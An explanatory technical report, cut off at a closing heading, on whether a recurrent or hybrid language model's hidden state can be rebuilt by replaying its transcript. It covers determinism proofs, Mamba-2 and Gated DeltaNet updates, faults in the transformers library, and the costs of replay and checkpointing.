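# Whether a language model's recurrent hidden state can be recovered from its transcript

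## Transcripts, hidden states and what it means to recover one

A recurrent language model processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carries a block of numbers, its hidden state, forward from each token to the next. The hidden state does not appear in the text. Suppose a model has read and written 10,000 tokens, and an operator then wipes its memory. Can someone who has only the text rebuild the lost state?

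A language model's recurrent hidden state can usually be recovered from its transcript. The state is the result of a computation, so anyone who runs the same computation on the same inputs gets the same state, as the next section proves. However, a transcript can omit some of the text the model took in, and some models also take in things that were never text, such as random numbers or a state carried over from an earlier session.

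### Tokens, weights and the generation loop

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, according to its model card. Each token number fits into 18 bits, so 10,000 tokens take up about 22 kilobytes. The model also has about nine billion weights, which are numbers learned in training. In ordinary use, they stay the same from the first token to the last.

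The model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The surrounding program picks one entry, adds it to the text and feeds it back in as the next input. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a widely used textbook by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), implements this loop in about a dozen lines of code. Its example is a toy model trained letter by letter on H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, which extends the prefix "it has" to "it has in the time the tim". During the six characters of the prefix, the loop updates the hidden state just as it does later, but it takes the next character from the prefix instead of making a prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this the warm-up period.

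A replay rebuilds a state by running the model a second time over recorded inputs, just as a warm-up runs it over a prefix. Once the 20 generated characters are recorded, they can serve as part of the prefix too. The state update depends only on the token and the old state, so it makes no difference whether a person typed the token or the model produced it.

(There is a small trap here. The loop never feeds the final character back in, so at the end of the run the state reflects 25 characters, although the text has 26. Someone who rebuilds the state has to stop at the same place.)

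### Recurrent state and key-value cache

In symbols, a recurrent network applies one rule over and over:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the old state and $h_t$ is the new one. Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Networks* gives a common version of $F$:

$$H_t = \phi(X_t W_{xh} + H_{t-1} W_{hh} + b_h)$$

The network multiplies the current input by one weight matrix and the old state by another, adds the two products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to get the new state. The matrices and the constant are the same at every step.

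State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks whose rule is simpler in one respect: the old state enters it only through multiplication and addition, with no nonlinear function around it. In Mamba-2, a widely used design, each layer has several heads (copies of the same mechanism that work in parallel), and the state of one head is a matrix $S$:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

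At each token, the layer shrinks the old matrix by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, then adds a new matrix made from two vectors, a value $v_t$ and a key $k_t$, which it computes from the current input. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, does nearly the same but first erases what the matrix held under the same key. Both designs also run a short convolution (a weighted sum over the last few inputs) before this update. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a system for saving and rebuilding such states on servers, and it counts those last few inputs as part of the layer's state. By that definition, someone who has rebuilt only $S$ must still recover those inputs.

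Transformers, the more familiar kind of language model, have attention layers that compare the current token with every earlier one. To avoid processing the earlier tokens again at each step, the serving program stores a key vector and a value vector for every past token in every attention layer, in what is called the key-value cache. The cache grows with the text, and a server can return it to an earlier point by dropping the later entries. A recurrent state stays the same size and each token overwrites it, so an earlier state survives only if someone saved a copy, called a checkpoint.

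Qwen3.5-9B has both kinds of memory, and their sizes can be calculated from its published dimensions. It has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers with 32 heads each, and each head holds a 128 by 128 matrix. That makes 12.6 million numbers, or 48 MiB at four bytes a number. Wang and Wang give 49.1 MiB for the complete recurrent state, which also includes the convolution inputs. The model's eight attention layers add 32 KiB of cache for every token (at two bytes a number), or about 312 MiB after 10,000 tokens. The recurrent state alone is more than two thousand times as large as the 22 kilobytes of text. This difference in size doesn't prevent the state from being rebuilt, because the weights supply the rest of what the computation needs.

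Models that combine the two are now common. A state of fixed size makes long texts cheap, but it also limits how exactly a model can recall a detail from far back, so designers keep some attention in the mix. They do it in various ways:

- Qwen3.5 places one attention layer after every three recurrent ones.
- Falcon-H1 runs a Mamba-2 branch and an attention branch side by side in every layer, as *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes.
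- NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 family consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (which carry nothing from token to token), with a few attention layers among them, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025).

Large models also use this hybrid design. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends it to 550 billion parameters, and NVIDIA kept it for the successors in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

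The wiped model is a hybrid. A recurrent layer halfway up the stack receives the output of the layers below it, some of which are attention layers, rather than the tokens themselves. Anyone starting from the text alone must therefore rerun the whole model, which also rebuilds the key-value cache.

### The transcript and the full input record

In this report, the transcript is the sequence of tokens, read and generated by the model, that a reader has. It may be incomplete, unlike the full input record, which contains every token and other input the model received, including any the reader never sees.

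The visible transcript matches the model's full input in a simple setting like the *Time Machine* example, but usually not in a deployed chat product. The serving software passes every conversation through a chat template, which wraps each turn in marker tokens that the chat window doesn't display. It may also add a system prompt at the start, containing developer instructions that the user can't read. When a new message arrives, the software reapplies the template to the whole history, and Wang and Wang note that the new version of an old turn can differ from the earlier one near the turn's end. An agent (a model that calls tools and acts on the results) also takes in the output of each tool, which can be much longer than anything the user sees. Some inputs aren't text. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has a vision encoder that turns pictures into vectors.

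A transcript stored as plain characters records slightly less than one stored as tokens. A model can write a word as several short tokens even when the tokenizer would encode the same letters as one long token. Retokenizing the text would then give a different sequence from the one the model processed.

### What a replay needs

Someone who wants to rebuild a state by replay needs five things:

1. The weights, in the version that the model was using at the time.
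2. The program that applies them, down to its arithmetic. Computers round the numbers they store, and rounding at different moments gives slightly different results. The software of Wang and Wang keeps a log of the points at which the original run rounded its state, and the replay rounds at the same points.
3. The initial state. This is usually zero. The code in Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Network Implementation from Scratch* fills the state with zeros unless the caller passes another one in, and that "unless" covers every case in which a session picks up where an earlier one stopped.
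4. Every input, in order, which means the full input record.
5. Any random numbers that affected the state.

The last item refers only to private randomness, meaning random numbers that change the hidden state and leave no record in the transcript. Standard recurrent layers have none of it when they generate text. Most language models do use random numbers to choose among the probable next tokens, but the chosen token is in the transcript, so a replay can use it without repeating the draw.

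A transcript supplies only item 4, and only if it is complete. Items 1 and 2 are public for an open-weight model like Qwen3.5-9B. For a closed model, only the developer has them, so an outsider cannot rebuild the state even with a complete transcript, but it remains just as recoverable for the developer.

### Exact, approximate and distributional recovery

"Recovering" a state can mean getting back the very same state, getting one that is close to it, or getting only the probabilities of the states it could have been. These are exact, approximate and distributional recovery. An invented model with a single number for its state shows all of them. Its rule is

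$$h_t = \tfrac{1}{2} h_{t-1} + x_t$$

and it starts from zero. After the inputs 1, 0, 1 the state has gone from 1 to 0.5 to 1.25.

A reader with all three inputs repeats the sums and gets 1.25, which is exact recovery. If the first input is missing and the reader starts from zero at the second, the result is 1, which is off by 0.25. Each further input the reader has would halve that error, so this is approximate recovery, and in this case the reader can tell how fast it improves. If the reader has the first and last inputs but can't make out the middle one, which was 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reader recovers a distribution in which the state is equally likely to be 1.25 or 1.75. No amount of computation will narrow that down, because the reader doesn't have the necessary information.

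Exact recovery is also possible on real hardware. Wang and Wang rebuilt recurrent states by replay and found them bit-for-bit identical to the states from an uninterrupted run over the same tokens. However, they replayed from a log of the inputs to each recurrent layer, so they didn't have to rerun the attention layers or anything else in between. Someone with only the text would have to rerun those parts as well, which can introduce small numerical differences.

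Wang and Wang also tested an approximate method called SuffixReplay, which starts from zero and rebuilds the recurrent state over at most 512 positions, however long the text is. Only 33% of the model's answers then matched, token for token, those of vLLM, the standard serving program they used as a reference. With exact checkpoints, 92% matched, and they attribute the remaining differences to rounding in cases where two tokens were nearly tied. On a task that requires following variables through a long text, SuffixReplay lost 13 to 17% of the reference accuracy at lengths of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. These results call for some caution because SuffixReplay competes with their own system, and they had to write their own version of it because its code was unreleased. Still, a poor reimplementation is unlikely to explain a gap between 33% and 92%, which suggests that an approximate state can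 change what the model writes.

### Reading the text out of the state

A similar-sounding but opposite research problem is to recover the text from the hidden state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) calls the map from a token sequence to its hidden states the forward direction and studies the inverse. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents a method for the inverse problem and proves that it recovers the exact prompt in time proportional to the prompt's length. This work matters for privacy because a company that stores or shares a model's hidden states may be revealing its users' text.

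Both papers deal with transformers, and they also use "hidden state" in a different sense, for the vectors inside the network at each position of the text. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, a text of 10,000 tokens gives 10,000 of these vectors. The recurrent state is a single block that stays the same size however long the text is.

The two problems are hard for different reasons. Inversion has a single right answer only if no two texts lead to the same hidden states, a property called injectivity, which these papers establish. Replay doesn't depend on it. For example, if a recurrent network multiplies everything by zero, its state is zero after any text, so anyone can compute the state from the text, but nobody can recover the text from the state. The person with the 10,000 tokens already has the text, so the replay gives the right state even if some other text would have produced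 the same one.

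## Why the same inputs give the same state

We can prove by induction that a replay reproduces the original state. The replayed and original states match at the start, and if they match at one step, they also match at the next.

### The proof

The claim is that $h_t$ depends only on the initial state $h_0$ and the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_t$.

At $t = 0$ this is trivially true. Now suppose it holds at position $t-1$, so that $h_{t-1}$ is some function $G_{t-1}$ of $h_0$ and the first $t-1$ inputs. The recurrent update then gives

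$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t) = F\big(G_{t-1}(h_0, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),\; x_t\big)$$

The right-hand side contains only $h_0$ and $x_1, \dots, x_t$, so the claim also holds at position $t$, and therefore at every position.

For this to work, $F$ must give the same new state whenever it gets the same old state and input, and it must be the same function in both runs. It can still be nonlinear, discard information, and have nine billion weights that nobody understands. Random numbers inside the update can violate the first condition, and weights that change during use can violate the second. Later sections deal with both problems.

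In the invented model from the previous section, $h_t = \tfrac{1}{2} h_{t-1} + x_t$, the inputs 1, 0, 1 took the state from 0 to 1, 0.5 and 1.25. Substituting each step into the next gives the last state directly in terms of the inputs:

$$h_3 = \tfrac{1}{8} h_0 + \tfrac{1}{4} x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} x_2 + x_3$$

The final state depends on the initial state as well as the inputs, so a replay has to start from the same initial state. If the model had started from 4 instead of 0, the same three inputs would have led to 1.75.

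### The update rules of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet

The Mamba-2 update from the previous section is

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The term $v_t k_t^{\top}$ stores the value under the key, and the layer reads from the state by multiplying it by a third vector, the query $q_t$. The layer computes the key, value, query and $\alpha_t$ from its own input at token $t$, so nothing else enters the update.

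Unrolling the rule over three tokens gives

$$S_3 = \alpha_3\alpha_2\alpha_1 S_0 + \alpha_3\alpha_2\, v_1 k_1^{\top} + \alpha_3\, v_2 k_2^{\top} + v_3 k_3^{\top}$$

and over $t$ tokens

$$S_t = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_i\Big) S_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{i=j+1}^{t} \alpha_i\Big) v_j k_j^{\top}$$

When $j = t$, the product is empty and equals 1. Each token adds one matrix to the state, and every later token shrinks that matrix. The invented model is the special case in which every $\alpha$ is one half and each token adds a single number instead of a matrix. Wang and Wang start the same sum from an arbitrary earlier position, so their software can begin a replay at any checkpoint.

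Gated DeltaNet comes from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*. Its update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer writes to the state. The factor in brackets removes part of the value already stored under the key $k_t$. Suppose the key has length 1, the stored value is 4, the new value is 10, and nothing decays ($\alpha_t = 1$). Mamba-2 would add the two values and store 14. Gated DeltaNet with $\beta_t = 0.5$ would add half of each and store 7. With $\beta_t$ close to 1, it would store nearly 10. Yang and colleagues introduced the rule because Mamba-2 can only shrink everything in the state at once, and they wanted a layer that could replace one item without changing the others.

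This update unrolls in the same way, except that matrices take the place of the shrink factors and their order matters. Both rules fit a general form that Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, use to introduce SuffixReplay, the approximate method from the previous section:

$$S_t = \mathcal{A}_t(S_{t-1}) + B_t, \qquad S_0 = 0$$

$\mathcal{A}_t$ is a linear transformation of the old state, and $B_t$ is the current token's contribution to the new state. The layer computes both from its input at token $t$. Liu and colleagues conclude that the state at any position is "a deterministic function" of the inputs up to that position, which the induction also shows.

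These layers use a short convolution, so $h_t$ must include the last few inputs as well as the matrix. At each token, the layer drops the oldest stored input and adds the newest. This update also has the form $F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, so the induction covers the matrix and the stored inputs together.

### Stacked layers

So far, "inputs" has meant the vectors a layer receives. A transcript contains only tokens, so we still need to show that the tokens determine the inputs to the higher layers.

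The first layer's input at position $t$ is a vector that the model looks up in a fixed table by the token's number. The layer's state after $t$ tokens therefore depends only on those tokens and the initial state. The layer computes its output from that state and the current input, so the output depends only on the same tokens and initial state. After some steps that treat each position separately, this output becomes the second layer's input. The second layer's inputs up to position $t$ thus depend only on tokens up to position $t$, and the induction applies to its state as well. The same argument applies to every later layer.

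An attention layer's output at position $t$ depends only on its inputs at positions 1 to $t$, because a component called the causal mask excludes later positions. Those inputs depend only on the tokens up to $t$, so the output does too.

In the second layer and above, the inputs that determine $\alpha_t$, $v_t$ and $k_t$ already reflect the whole text so far, so tokens don't make separate contributions to the state. Changing the third token can change what a layer adds to its state at the five-hundredth token and how much it shrinks the existing state.

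The argument also requires that no layer use anything from a later position. During decode, when the model generates one token at a time, the later tokens don't exist yet. During prefill, when the model processes a whole text at once, all the tokens are in memory together, so the code must prevent later tokens from affecting earlier ones.

### Comparison with the key-value cache

A text determines the key-value cache just as completely as it determines the recurrent state. Each attention layer updates its cache by appending the current token's key and value to a list, which is also a rule for making a new state from an old state and an input.

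A cache keeps its old entries when a new one is added, whereas a recurrent state is overwritten. If the invented model kept a cache, it would hold 1, 0, 1, and deleting the last entry would restore 1, 0. Its recurrent state is instead 1.25, and you can't tell from that number alone that the previous state was 0.5.

This matters when a program returns to an earlier point in a text, for example because a user edits a message or an agent tries a second approach after a tool call. With a hybrid model, the server can truncate the cache to that point, but for the recurrent layers it needs a checkpoint from exactly there or must replay the text from an earlier one. Liu and colleagues calculate that one checkpoint of Qwen3.5-4B is roughly 1,500 times as large as the cache entries for one token, so saving a checkpoint at every token isn't realistic.

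(Even a cache can only be cut from the end. Above the first layer, the entry for token 50 depends on tokens 1 to 50, so deleting token 3 from the middle would leave every later entry out of date.)

Liu and colleagues also write that nobody can roll a recurrent state back algebraically. For Mamba-2 this is a little too strong. The update can run in reverse:

$$S_{t-1} = \frac{S_t - v_t k_t^{\top}}{\alpha_t}$$

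In the invented model, $(1.25 - 1)/0.5$ gives back 0.5. However, the reverse step needs the values of $v_t$, $k_t$ and $\alpha_t$ in every layer, and a server normally discards those. Each division also enlarges any rounding error in the state. If every $\alpha$ is one half, going back 30 tokens multiplies the error by about a billion. Reversing Gated DeltaNet is even harder, because when $\beta_t$ is close to 1 the update erases almost all of what the state held under the key $k_t$. In practice, the only dependable way to get an earlier state is to compute it forward from an even earlier one.

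### Why random sampling does no harm

Because language models usually sample their next token, running the same prompt twice can produce two different texts and two different states. This seems to contradict the proof, but the randomness comes in before the token exists. If $u_t$ is the random number that the program draws after position $t$, and $C$ is the rule for choosing a token, then

$$x_{t+1} = C(h_t, u_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

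The random number appears in the first equation but not the second, so it affects the new state only through the token, which the transcript records.

Suppose the invented model has read 1 and 0, so its state is 0.5, and a coin toss decides whether the next input is 0 or 1. Before the toss, the next state could be 0.25 or 1.25. If the transcript shows that the input was 1, the state is 1.25. Someone would need the random seed and sampling settings only to regenerate lost tokens.

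### Testing the property in real code

The proof is about formulas, and a program can contain mistakes that its formula does not. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, describe a test for one kind of mistake. They define a property called prefix invariance: if two token sequences are identical up to some position, every layer must produce identical numbers for both of them up to that position. Their test works as follows:

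1. Make a random sequence of tokens, and a copy of it in which only the last token is different.
2. Run the model on both, with caching switched off, and record the output of every layer at every position.
3. Ignore the last position, where the outputs ought to differ. For each layer, find the largest difference at any earlier position.
4. If some layer shows a difference, the first such layer is where the fault lies.

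In each of the eight models that Kim and colleagues tested first, the difference was exactly zero in every layer, because both runs do the same arithmetic on the same numbers up to the last position.

They also inserted faults to see whether the test would find them. They used eight types of fault, such as shifting a layer's output one position earlier or mixing in an average over the whole text. They put each type into an early, a middle and a late layer of each of the eight models, which made 192 trials. The test identified the right layer in all 192. Engineers more commonly check the attention mask, which two of the models don't have. That check found none of the faults, because the faults left the mask correct.

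In a smaller set of 96 trials, Kim and colleagues also compared only the model's final outputs, as people already do informally, and this detected every fault. Their own test adds the ability to locate the fault.

A result of zero can also mean that the test isn't working. Three Falcon-H1 models showed zero difference in every layer, even after Kim and colleagues inserted faults, because the models, as loaded on that machine, gave the same output whatever the input was. Kim and colleagues then accepted a zero in this first survey only if the test could find inserted faults in the same loaded model.

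### The axis error in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H

These first tests all used sequences of 48 tokens. With longer sequences, Kim and colleagues found that two released models let information from later tokens reach earlier positions. The models were Zyphra's Zamba2-1.2B, which Hugging Face's *Zamba2* describes as a hybrid of Mamba-2 and transformer layers, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B, also a hybrid. The fault was in the open-source library transformers, which many researchers use to run such models.

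During prefill, a program processes a long text in chunks, because updating the state one token at a time makes poor use of a graphics processor. It computes each chunk's contribution to the state separately, then combines these contributions to get the state at the end of each chunk. Yang and colleagues describe this method for both Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. In exact arithmetic, it gives the same states as the token-by-token rule.

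The invented model shows how the combining step works and how it can go wrong. Let each chunk be one token long. The contributions are then simply the inputs 1, 0 and 1, and the following factors say how much of each contribution is left at each point:

| State after | Factor for input 1 | Factor for input 2 | Factor for input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
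| Input 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

For each row, the correct code multiplies every factor by its input and adds the results. This gives 1, 0.5 and 1.25, as before.

The faulty code adds down the columns, which gives totals of 1.75, 1.5 and 1, and multiplies these by the inputs to get the states 1.75, 0 and 1. The table has one axis for the chunk that receives a contribution and another for the chunk that makes it. The library's Mamba-2 code rearranges the axes and then sums over the contributing chunks. The Zamba2 and Nemotron-H code omits this rearrangement and sums over the receiving chunks.

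In the invented model the factors never change, so the incorrect value of 1.75 contains no information about later inputs. A Mamba-2 layer, however, computes its factors from the text. Suppose the third token set its factor to 0.9 instead of 0.5. The bottom-left entry of the table would become 0.45 instead of 0.25, and the faulty code would give 1.95 instead of 1.75 for the state after the first token. That state would then depend on the third token. The state after the last token is also wrong, because it is missing the 0.25 that should remain from the first input.

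The measurements fit this explanation. In Zamba2, which uses chunks of 256 tokens, Kim and colleagues changed one token at position 400 of a 512-token text. The outputs changed by up to 0.011 from position 256 onwards (counting from zero). Earlier outputs stayed the same because the first chunk has no previous chunk and starts from a zero state. Nemotron-H, which uses chunks of 128 tokens, showed a difference of exactly zero for texts of up to 128 tokens and 0.74 for a text of 192.

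A 48-token test can't reveal the fault because the whole text fits into one chunk, so there is no second chunk to combine with it. Even 257 tokens aren't enough for Zamba2, because the second chunk then contains only the token that the test changes, and the change has no earlier position in that chunk to reach. Kim and colleagues concluded that a test sequence must be longer than any chunk or window size in the model.

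They replaced the three faulty lines with the corresponding lines from the Mamba-2 code, and the difference at earlier positions fell to exactly zero in both models. This is better evidence than reading the code because it shows that those lines caused the whole leak.

The leak in the two models comes from one mistake that somebody copied, since the faulty lines are identical in both files. It affects only the version of the code written in PyTorch, a general-purpose framework, which runs when specialized graphics-processor routines are not installed. Servers often have those routines, and Kim and colleagues could not test them. Two other models, Jamba and Granite, showed differences of around 0.00001. Kim and colleagues attributed these to rounding because they stayed about the same size when the change to the input was larger, whereas the difference in Zamba2 grew more than a hundredfold.

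### A restart from zero in Qwen3.5

Another fault in the same library affected Qwen3.5, the wiped model's family. The change record SemanticDiff's *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* describes it. When a program had processed part of a text and then passed in several more tokens at once, the Gated DeltaNet layers started from zero instead of using their saved state. They continued correctly if the program passed in one token at a time.

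In the invented model, this is like reaching a state of 0.5 after reading 1 and 0, then computing the next state as $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0 + 1 = 1$ instead of 1.25. No error message appeared. Programs pass in several tokens at once when they split a long prompt into pieces and during speculative decoding, where a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.

The fix passes the saved state into the chunk computation and puts the last few inputs back in front of the convolution. Its developers added a test that feeds in the same token once alone and once as the first of several, then compares the two outputs. On the old code, every number in the outputs differed. Qwen3-Next had the same fault, and OLMo-Hybrid had a related one in its convolution. OverCtrl, a site that reproduces the library's release notes, lists the Qwen3.5 fix under version 5.7.0, the version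 in which Kim and colleagues found the axis error.

Both faults matter for replay because the original run and the replay usually divide the text differently. The original model read the prompt in one or more pieces and then wrote its answer one token at a time, while a replay would normally prefill the whole transcript. With correct code, the division affects only rounding. With the Qwen3.5 fault, replaying 10,000 tokens in five pieces of 2,000 would leave recurrent states that had started from zero at token 8,001.

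If the original run used faulty code, replaying the transcript with a corrected version gives the state the model should have had, which may differ from the state it actually had. Faulty code is still deterministic, so running the same version of the program and dividing the text in the same way recovers the original state.

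## What it costs to compute a state again

Replaying 10,000 tokens through Qwen3.5-9B takes about half a second on one NVIDIA A800, a data-centre graphics processor. This estimate is based on Wang and Wang's measurement of 53.7 microseconds per token for prefill. Generating the same text would take more than eight minutes at 50 milliseconds per token, the time their tests allowed a server.

Replaying a transcript is faster than generating it because all the tokens already exist. During decode, the processor rereads the model's weights from memory for every new token, which takes most of the time. During prefill, it reads them once for a large group of tokens (up to 2,048 in these tests) and spends its time on arithmetic.

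### Three ways to get a state

Someone who wants the state after token $t$ can do one of the following:

- Run the whole model over tokens 1 to $t$.
- Load a checkpoint from an earlier position $c$ and run the whole model over tokens $c+1$ to $t$.
- Load the checkpoint and apply only the recurrent updates, using a log of the inputs that each recurrent layer received after position $c$.

Running the whole model from the start takes the most work, but it needs no saved data apart from the full input record. (In Qwen3.5-9B it can stop slightly early. The last of the 32 layers is an attention layer, and no recurrent layer depends on its output.)

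Restarting from a checkpoint gives the same state, by the induction in the previous section. In *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving*, Shirokikh and Nikolenko (2026) found that outputs after a restart matched those of a full prefill on all their datasets. With a hybrid model, the restart also needs the key-value cache for the first $c$ tokens.

Replaying from logged inputs requires a log of the keys, values and decay factors of every recurrent layer. Getting these from the transcript would require running the model, which would produce the state anyway. The method is therefore useful only to an operator who recorded them during the original run.

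### Replaying only the recurrent updates

Wang and Wang's system, FrontierReplay, uses such a log to create checkpoints in the middle of a prompt. A prefill pass saves only the state after its last token. To save a state from the middle, earlier systems had to end the pass there and process the remaining tokens in another pass. Splitting the prompt this way raised the number of prefill steps by 44 to 86% on chat, coding-agent and tree-search workloads, with the same checkpoints and tokens.

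FrontierReplay avoids the cut as follows:

1. It keeps a copy of the state from the start of the pass.
2. It runs the pass to the end and copies the inputs of every recurrent layer into a log, up to the position where it wants a checkpoint. This stretch can be at most 1,024 tokens long.
3. Starting from the saved copy, it applies the recurrent updates to the logged inputs and saves the resulting state.
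4. It deletes the log.

The replay skips attention, the feed-forward layers and the output of each recurrent layer, but as mentioned earlier, the resulting states are still exact.

For Qwen3.5-9B, a replay has a fixed cost of 1.48 milliseconds plus 3.89 microseconds per token. For 1,024 tokens:

$$1.48\ \text{ms} + 1{,}024 \times 3.89\ \mu\text{s} \approx 5.5\ \text{ms}$$

A prefill of the same tokens takes 1,024 × 53.7 µs, or about 55 ms. The replay is 13.8 times faster per token, but the fixed overhead makes it only ten times faster for these 1,024 tokens. By these figures, the replay wouldn't save any time below about 30 tokens.

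The same calculation for all five models that Wang and Wang measured gives:

| Model | Replay of 1,024 tokens | Prefill of 1,024 tokens | Log for 1,024 tokens | One checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.5 ms | 23 ms | 363 MiB | 49.1 MiB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.5 ms | 55 ms | 363 MiB | 49.1 MiB |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.8 ms | 207 ms | 957 MiB | 146.8 MiB |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 4.1 ms | 34 ms | 312 MiB | 66.9 MiB |
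| Falcon-H1-34B | 8.7 ms | 247 ms | 729 MiB | 146.1 MiB |

Excluding the fixed overhead, replay ranges from 5.8 times faster per token than prefill (Qwen3.5-4B) to 36.9 times faster (Falcon-H1-34B). The speedup is greater for large models because the recurrent state grows more slowly than the rest of the model. For example, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B have recurrent states of the same size and replay at the same speed, but prefill takes more than twice as long in the 9B model.

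For Qwen3.5-9B, the log takes more memory than a checkpoint once it covers more than about 139 tokens. A log of the whole 10,000-token text would take about 3.5 GiB, more than 160,000 times as much as the text itself. Half of the logs in Wang and Wang's tests covered 96 tokens or fewer.

### Where to keep checkpoints

A server can't save a state at every token, so it has to choose positions. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Marconi* that saving a state every 16 tokens would take 17.4 GB for a single 10,000-token text in a hybrid model with seven billion weights. In a test that saved one every 32 tokens, later requests reused only 0.4% of the saved states, compared with 25% of the key-value entries.

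Suppose a server keeps $M$ checkpoints along a text of $N$ tokens, and the next request is equally likely to share any number of those tokens. Shirokikh and Nikolenko prove that even spacing is then best. If a request branches off between two neighbouring checkpoints that are $g$ tokens apart, the server must recompute between 0 and $g-1$ tokens, depending on the branch point. Summed over all the branch points in the gap, this comes to $g(g-1)/2$ tokens. Because the sum grows with the square of the gap, lengthening one of two equal gaps adds more recomputation than shortening the other removes. Two gaps of 1,000 tokens give a total of 999,000, while gaps of 500 and 1,500 give 1,249,000.

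With even spacing, the server recomputes about

$$\frac{N}{2(M+1)}$$

tokens on average. For the 10,000-token text, nine checkpoints take 442 MiB and leave an average of 500 tokens to recompute, or about 27 ms of prefill. With 99 checkpoints, the average falls to 50 tokens, but the checkpoints take 4.7 GiB.

In practice, some branching points are much more likely than others. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the next request shares exactly the first $t$ tokens, and let $D(m, j)$ be the lowest expected recomputation for requests that share up to $j$ tokens, using $m$ checkpoints. Shirokikh and Nikolenko find the best positions with the rule

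$$D(m, j) = \min_{1 \le s \le j} \Big( D(m-1, s-1) + \sum_{t=s}^{j} p_t\,(t-s) \Big)$$

Here $s$ is the position of the last checkpoint. The sum covers requests that can start from it, and $D(m-1, s-1)$ covers those that branch off before it. A program can fill in the table in time proportional to $N \times M$.

Suppose 90% of requests share a document that ends at token 8,000 and 10% share only its first 3,000 tokens. A single checkpoint at token 5,000 leaves 3,000 tokens to recompute in both cases. A single checkpoint at token 8,000 leaves none for the first group and 3,000 for the second, an average of 300 per request.

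Marconi uses simpler rules. It keeps a tree of past requests, in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. When a new request diverges from an earlier one partway through, Marconi stores a state at that point, because a shared beginning is often a system prompt that later requests will repeat. It also stores the state after the last generated token, where a conversation normally continues. When memory runs out, it chooses which entries to delete based on how recently each was used and how much computation each saves per byte.

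Wang and Wang tested Marconi and Sparse Prefix Caching against vLLM's standard caching on two models and four workloads, counting the requests each system completed per second within set time limits. Marconi did worse than vLLM in six of the eight combinations, and Sparse Prefix Caching did worse in all eight. Wang and Wang attribute Sparse Prefix Caching's results to the extra prefill cuts. Marconi saves a checkpoint after the last generated token, but the chat template can change the end of the old turn. The new prompt may then stop matching the old text just before the checkpoint, and the server has to start from an earlier one.

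FrontierReplay finds this position in advance by applying the template to two sample conversations and checking where the old turn changes. This covers most cases, because 79 to 100% of the reusable tokens in the workloads were in stretches that ended at a turn boundary. Wang and Wang again tested competing systems on their own software, but they checked their version of Marconi's rules against the original code.

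Agents make it harder to predict where the model will need to resume, because they can shorten an old tool result or go back and revise an earlier step. *HiState* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Marconi's) therefore saves checkpoints at intervals. With Qwen3.5-9B, saving one every 1,024 tokens of a 32,000-token text takes about 1.6 GB, more than the 1.1 GB the key-value cache takes. However, resuming requires only one checkpoint, along with the whole cache up to that point. HiState puts old checkpoints on a solid-state drive, where loading one takes an estimated 10.9 ms instead of 0.8 ms from ordinary memory. Moving the cache there would raise its loading time from 16.8 to 231.5 ms.

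### Recomputing a transformer's cache

The same choice between storing and recomputing exists for ordinary transformers. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six transformers with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. Each model generated 30 tokens, always choosing the most probable one, once with a key-value cache and once without, recomputing everything at each step. Both runs produced the same text on every model.

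Qasim and colleagues also propose KV-Direct, a method that discards old keys and values and stores the residual vectors from which the model computes them. These vectors pass from layer to layer at each position. To recompute a key or value, the program normalizes the residual vector, multiplies it by a weight matrix and, for keys, applies a rotation that depends on the token's position. According to the paper, storing the residual vectors takes 5 KB per token on Gemma 3 4B, compared with 136 KB for the keys and values.

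The 5 KB figure is misleading, though, because it counts only one residual vector per token. The vector changes from layer to layer, and recomputing the keys in layer 20 with a single multiplication requires the vector from layer 20. Storing a vector for each of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers would take 170 KB per token, more than the cache. Storing only the vector that enters the first layer would take 5 KB, but that vector is just the token's entry in the embedding table, and getting from there to layer 20 means running the model again. Under the paper's equations, KV-Direct therefore can't both store only 5 KB per token and recompute each layer's keys with a single multiplication.

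### How the cost grows with length

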